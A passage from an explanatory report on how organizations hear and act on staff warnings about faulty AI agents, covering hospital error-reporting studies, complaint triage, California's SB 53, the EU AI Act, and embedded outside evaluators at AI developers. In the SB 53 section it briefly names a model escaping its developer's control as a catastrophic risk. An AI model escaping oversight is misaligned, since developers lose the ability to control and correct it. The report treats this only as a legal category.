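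*Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026) doesn't fill the gap either. It describes an AI agent that interviewed students at MIT's business school by phone about their courses. The researchers expected students to be candid with an interviewer that seemed attentive but didn't judge them. They deliberately didn't compare the interviews with written surveys, so the study can't show whether students told the AI anything they would have left off a form. Unlike staff, students also don't have to worry that their comments will get them fired.

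There is better evidence for formal systems that track each concern until someone deals with it. Tamme and Levin cite a working paper by Romney and colleagues (2024), who analyzed 555 occasions over four years when employees raised an issue. On average, the organization acted on 71.1% of them, and on 83.1% of the urgent ones. Reports of problems tended to get a more urgent response than ideas for improvement, which made action more likely. These figures show that telling management about a problem isn't always futile, but they leave out anything employees never raised, and many of the issues were probably easier to fix than a fault in a system the company had spent millions on.

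### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

Once a channel is open, leaders will want to know whether it works, but the obvious measure, the number of reports, is hard to interpret. In the early 1990s, the researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital nursing units. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but they had higher error rates.

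Edmondson checked whether the better teams had sicker patients, but adjusting for this made the link between teamwork and error rates slightly stronger. She then suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the teamwork survey, observed each unit and interviewed the nurses. He found that the units differed greatly in how openly people discussed errors. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, the rate of detected errors rose almost in a straight line with openness. In one of the stricter units, a nurse described being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake.

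Edmondson defines psychological safety as the shared belief that people can admit a mistake or raise a concern without being humiliated or punished. A survey covered in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit 'I don't know'* (2026) found that AI makes people more reluctant to admit ignorance. An employee who can't tell whether an agent's answer is right may therefore approve it rather than ask.

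CIO Insight's *Forgive and Remember* (2003) illustrates the finding with two hospital units, one that reports one drug error in every 500 patient days and another that reports one in every 50. The first could be the more dangerous unit if its nurses hide their mistakes, even though most people would rather be a patient there.

A low count of reported errors can also mean that few errors happened. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* reviewed six studies of medication errors, and four of them linked better attitudes to safety with fewer errors. Several relied on nurses' own accounts, but one used incident records and found fewer errors in units with a better safety culture. *Psychological safety and patient safety* reviewed nine studies, and five found a significant relationship between psychological safety and patient safety. It concluded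 that researchers can read both high and low reporting rates in two ways. Edmondson's eight units are a good reason to distrust a low count, but they are too few to show that a low count usually means staff are not reporting errors.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent handles 1,000 claims a month at each of two branches. At the first, 20 claims have faults and staff report 15 of them. At the second, 50 have faults and staff report 5. Head office sees three times as many reports from the first branch and might well pause the rollout there while giving the second branch's agent more work. It could avoid this mistake by having someone recheck 500 random claims from each branch. The samples would contain about 10 faulty claims from the first branch and 25 from the second.

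A drop in the number of reports is just as ambiguous, as it was with Spokane's tickets. An employer could ask the people who used to file reports why they stopped.

Many faults are never reported. Edmondson and Anita Tucker later analyzed the working days of 26 nurses at nine hospitals with a reputation for good nursing. Each nurse ran into a problem about once an hour, such as a missing drug or piece of equipment. In 93% of cases the nurse found a quick fix and carried on. The nurse also told someone who could conceivably prevent the problem in only 7% of cases. At that rate, a nurse who meets eight problems in a shift would report one about every two shifts. The nurses stayed quiet because they had patients waiting and saw solving problems on their own as part of being good at the job, not because they were afraid or indifferent.

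Encouraging staff to report problems won't help much if reporting takes ten minutes and the workaround takes one. Agent software could do most of the reporting for them. When an employee rejects or corrects the agent's output, a button could send the case to a reviewer with the log of what the agent did. The software could also flag repeated requests, to catch cases where an employee keeps asking until an invoice is right. Staff would need to know that the reviewer was looking for faults in the agent and not in them.

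### Separating a safety warning from other objections

A working channel will also collect many complaints unrelated to safety, because some people object to an AI rollout over their pay, status or job. *Problem with your AI coworker?* (Dunham, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, largely because of fears about jobs. These worries are legitimate, but an engineer who can fix an agent can't do much about them.

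Some staff may go beyond objecting. Jamie MacLennan, an executive at Telus Health, which provides health services to employers, said its research was finding "a significant number" of employees who actively sabotage their company's AI strategy. Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) covered the remarks, which MacLennan made at Telus Health's own event, but it doesn't define sabotage or give a percentage for it. Deliberately feeding an agent false records is clearly sabotage. Some people might also count refusing to use a tool or quietly doing a task by hand, but some staff do those things because the tool is bad.

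MacLennan blamed poor communication. He said that younger staff in particular hear that AI will take their jobs, and asked, "why would staff not behave negatively or destructively?" About a third of chief executives say they intend to use AI to cut staff, which means many of these employees have understood their employers' plans correctly.

A leader who has read about sabotage may start to suspect it behind every complaint, which would make the deaf effect worse. But a person's motive is weak evidence about whether their report is true, and the report is usually easier to check than the motive. Someone who fears being replaced by an agent has reason to exaggerate its faults, but also to look harder for them than anyone else does.

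Suppose Marta, who reviews the insurer's policy changes, writes: "This thing is here to replace us. We're checking twice as many changes for the same money, and it's still using last year's flood rules." It would be better to consider the fear of replacement, the extra work for the same pay, and the outdated flood rules separately than to label the whole message resistance to change, as a busy manager easily could.

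The claim about flood rules is a safety warning, and its truth doesn't depend on how Marta feels about her job. Someone can test it in an hour by looking at ten recent flood policies. If she is right, that afternoon the company can stop the agent from changing flood policies and leave it running on everything else. Her fear of being replaced needs an honest answer from whoever plans staffing. Her complaint about checking twice as many changes is both a safety warning and a staffing concern, because it is about pay but also means she has less time to check each change.

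This works because checking a complaint takes much less effort than acting on it. The head of the garden centre's stock project had forty complaints in one week. At half an hour each, checking them all would take 20 hours, which is a lot for one person but a small burden compared with wrong stock figures at thirty more branches. Checking a complaint should therefore require much weaker evidence than stopping the rollout.

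A larger rollout produces too many complaints to spend half an hour on each. At that rate, Spokane's 240 tickets a day would have kept 15 people busy full time. The organization has to sort reports first, and the most useful way is by how badly someone could get hurt if the report is true. VA's patient safety managers sorted reports this way.

Requiring staff to prove harm when they raise a warning would go too far. Pittsburgh's doctors could have shown that they were waiting longer for drugs, but not that more children were dying. A vague report from an experienced employee may be the first sign of a fault that no single employee can see in full. The organization can keep the report on file and look for others like it.

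Employees also need somewhere to take these complaints. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a US research organization, proposes a "robot relations" function that would train staff and, as Dunham describes it, help them when an agent does something they don't understand or didn't ask for. West thinks it could be part of human resources (HR) or separate from it. This is still only a proposal, and HR may not be the best place for it. In a survey of 4,583 HR professionals cited by Dunham, 52% said implementing new HR technology was among the things they felt least prepared to do. An HR office might handle Marta's worries about her job well, but it would also need the power to suspend an agent, or direct access to someone who has that power.

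### Whistleblower and employer rules in California and the EU

An employee whose warning fails inside the organization may want to take it elsewhere. The law now protects some people who take warnings about AI outside their organization, but few of them work at organizations that only use AI and don't develop it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, from punishing covered employees for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has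 broken the Act.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The updates address a failure in Spokane, where staff heard almost nothing about their tickets, and the quarterly sharing addresses one in Canada, where the deputy minister heard about Phoenix only from the people running it. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports the office receives, which may show whether anyone uses these protections.

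The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a developer's staff and its contractors. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A payroll failure like Phoenix isn't one of those kinds, even though Phoenix cost several billion dollars. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but deploying an unreliable agent isn't necessarily illegal.

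The European Union's AI Act puts duties on organizations that use AI, which it calls deployers. An employer that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. The employer must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at work.

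The duty to suspend use is the closest thing in either law to a rule that stops a rollout. It begins when the employer has reason to suspect a risk, and an employer that had received a written warning from staff would find it hard to argue later that it had no such reason.

These duties are not in force yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

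| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act's duties on employers | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and staff monitoring; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
| Whom it helps | Staff at frontier developers who handle catastrophic risks | Workers and others affected by high-risk systems | Employees, contractors and others who report a breach |
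| Whom it leaves out | Other staff, contractors, and everyone at companies that only use AI | People affected by any system that isn't high-risk | People who report a fault that breaks no law |

Most of the agents discussed so far would probably not count as high-risk. The EU's list covers AI that decides who gets hired, promoted or dismissed, and AI that monitors employees' performance. It doesn't cover an agent merely because it writes code or pays invoices. It includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not for flood insurance, so it wouldn't cover Marta's agent. Oddly, if an employer in the EU had agents report on how much each employee used AI, as Mimecast does, the reporting system could well be high-risk even though the tools it tracked were not.

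The duty to inform workers also doesn't give them a right to refuse or even to be consulted, although national laws on works councils may. The EU Whistleblower Directive helps more with reporting, because it requires employers with at least 50 workers to have a confidential internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. But it protects only reports about breaches of certain EU laws, and an employer that neglects its duties for a high-risk hiring system won't be in breach of them until December 2027.

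### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both laws rely on an insider to come forward. AI developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

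This is a considerable change from earlier arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as tests of its models that could confirm its safety claims or add evidence about them. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the model, its unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about the evaluation. Readers of such a report can't tell whether a finding is missing because METR didn't make it or because OpenAI objected.

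Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay might matter. Gartner delivered its warning about Phoenix 13 days before the launch, so a month's delay would have made the warning too late to stop it.

METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows the strength and limits of these terms. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An assessor who needed the company's approval might not have been able to publish that. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found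 most informative, on the plausible grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

METR had dealt with redactions before. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR had seen five passages that the public version of the report left out. It tried to mark where its conclusions depended on private evidence, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they can't check.

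Anthropic compares its METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only tell Anthropic and the public what it found. Anthropic's executives still decide whether to stop. The arrangement also covers Anthropic but not its customers, so a nurse or claims reviewer whose employer has deployed a faulty agent does not benefit directly.

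An ordinary employer could still copy the parts that would have helped most with Phoenix, where the executives controlled the outside review. It could let its reviewers read the agent's logs, choose which frontline staff to talk to, and send their report straight to the board before the next group of offices goes live.
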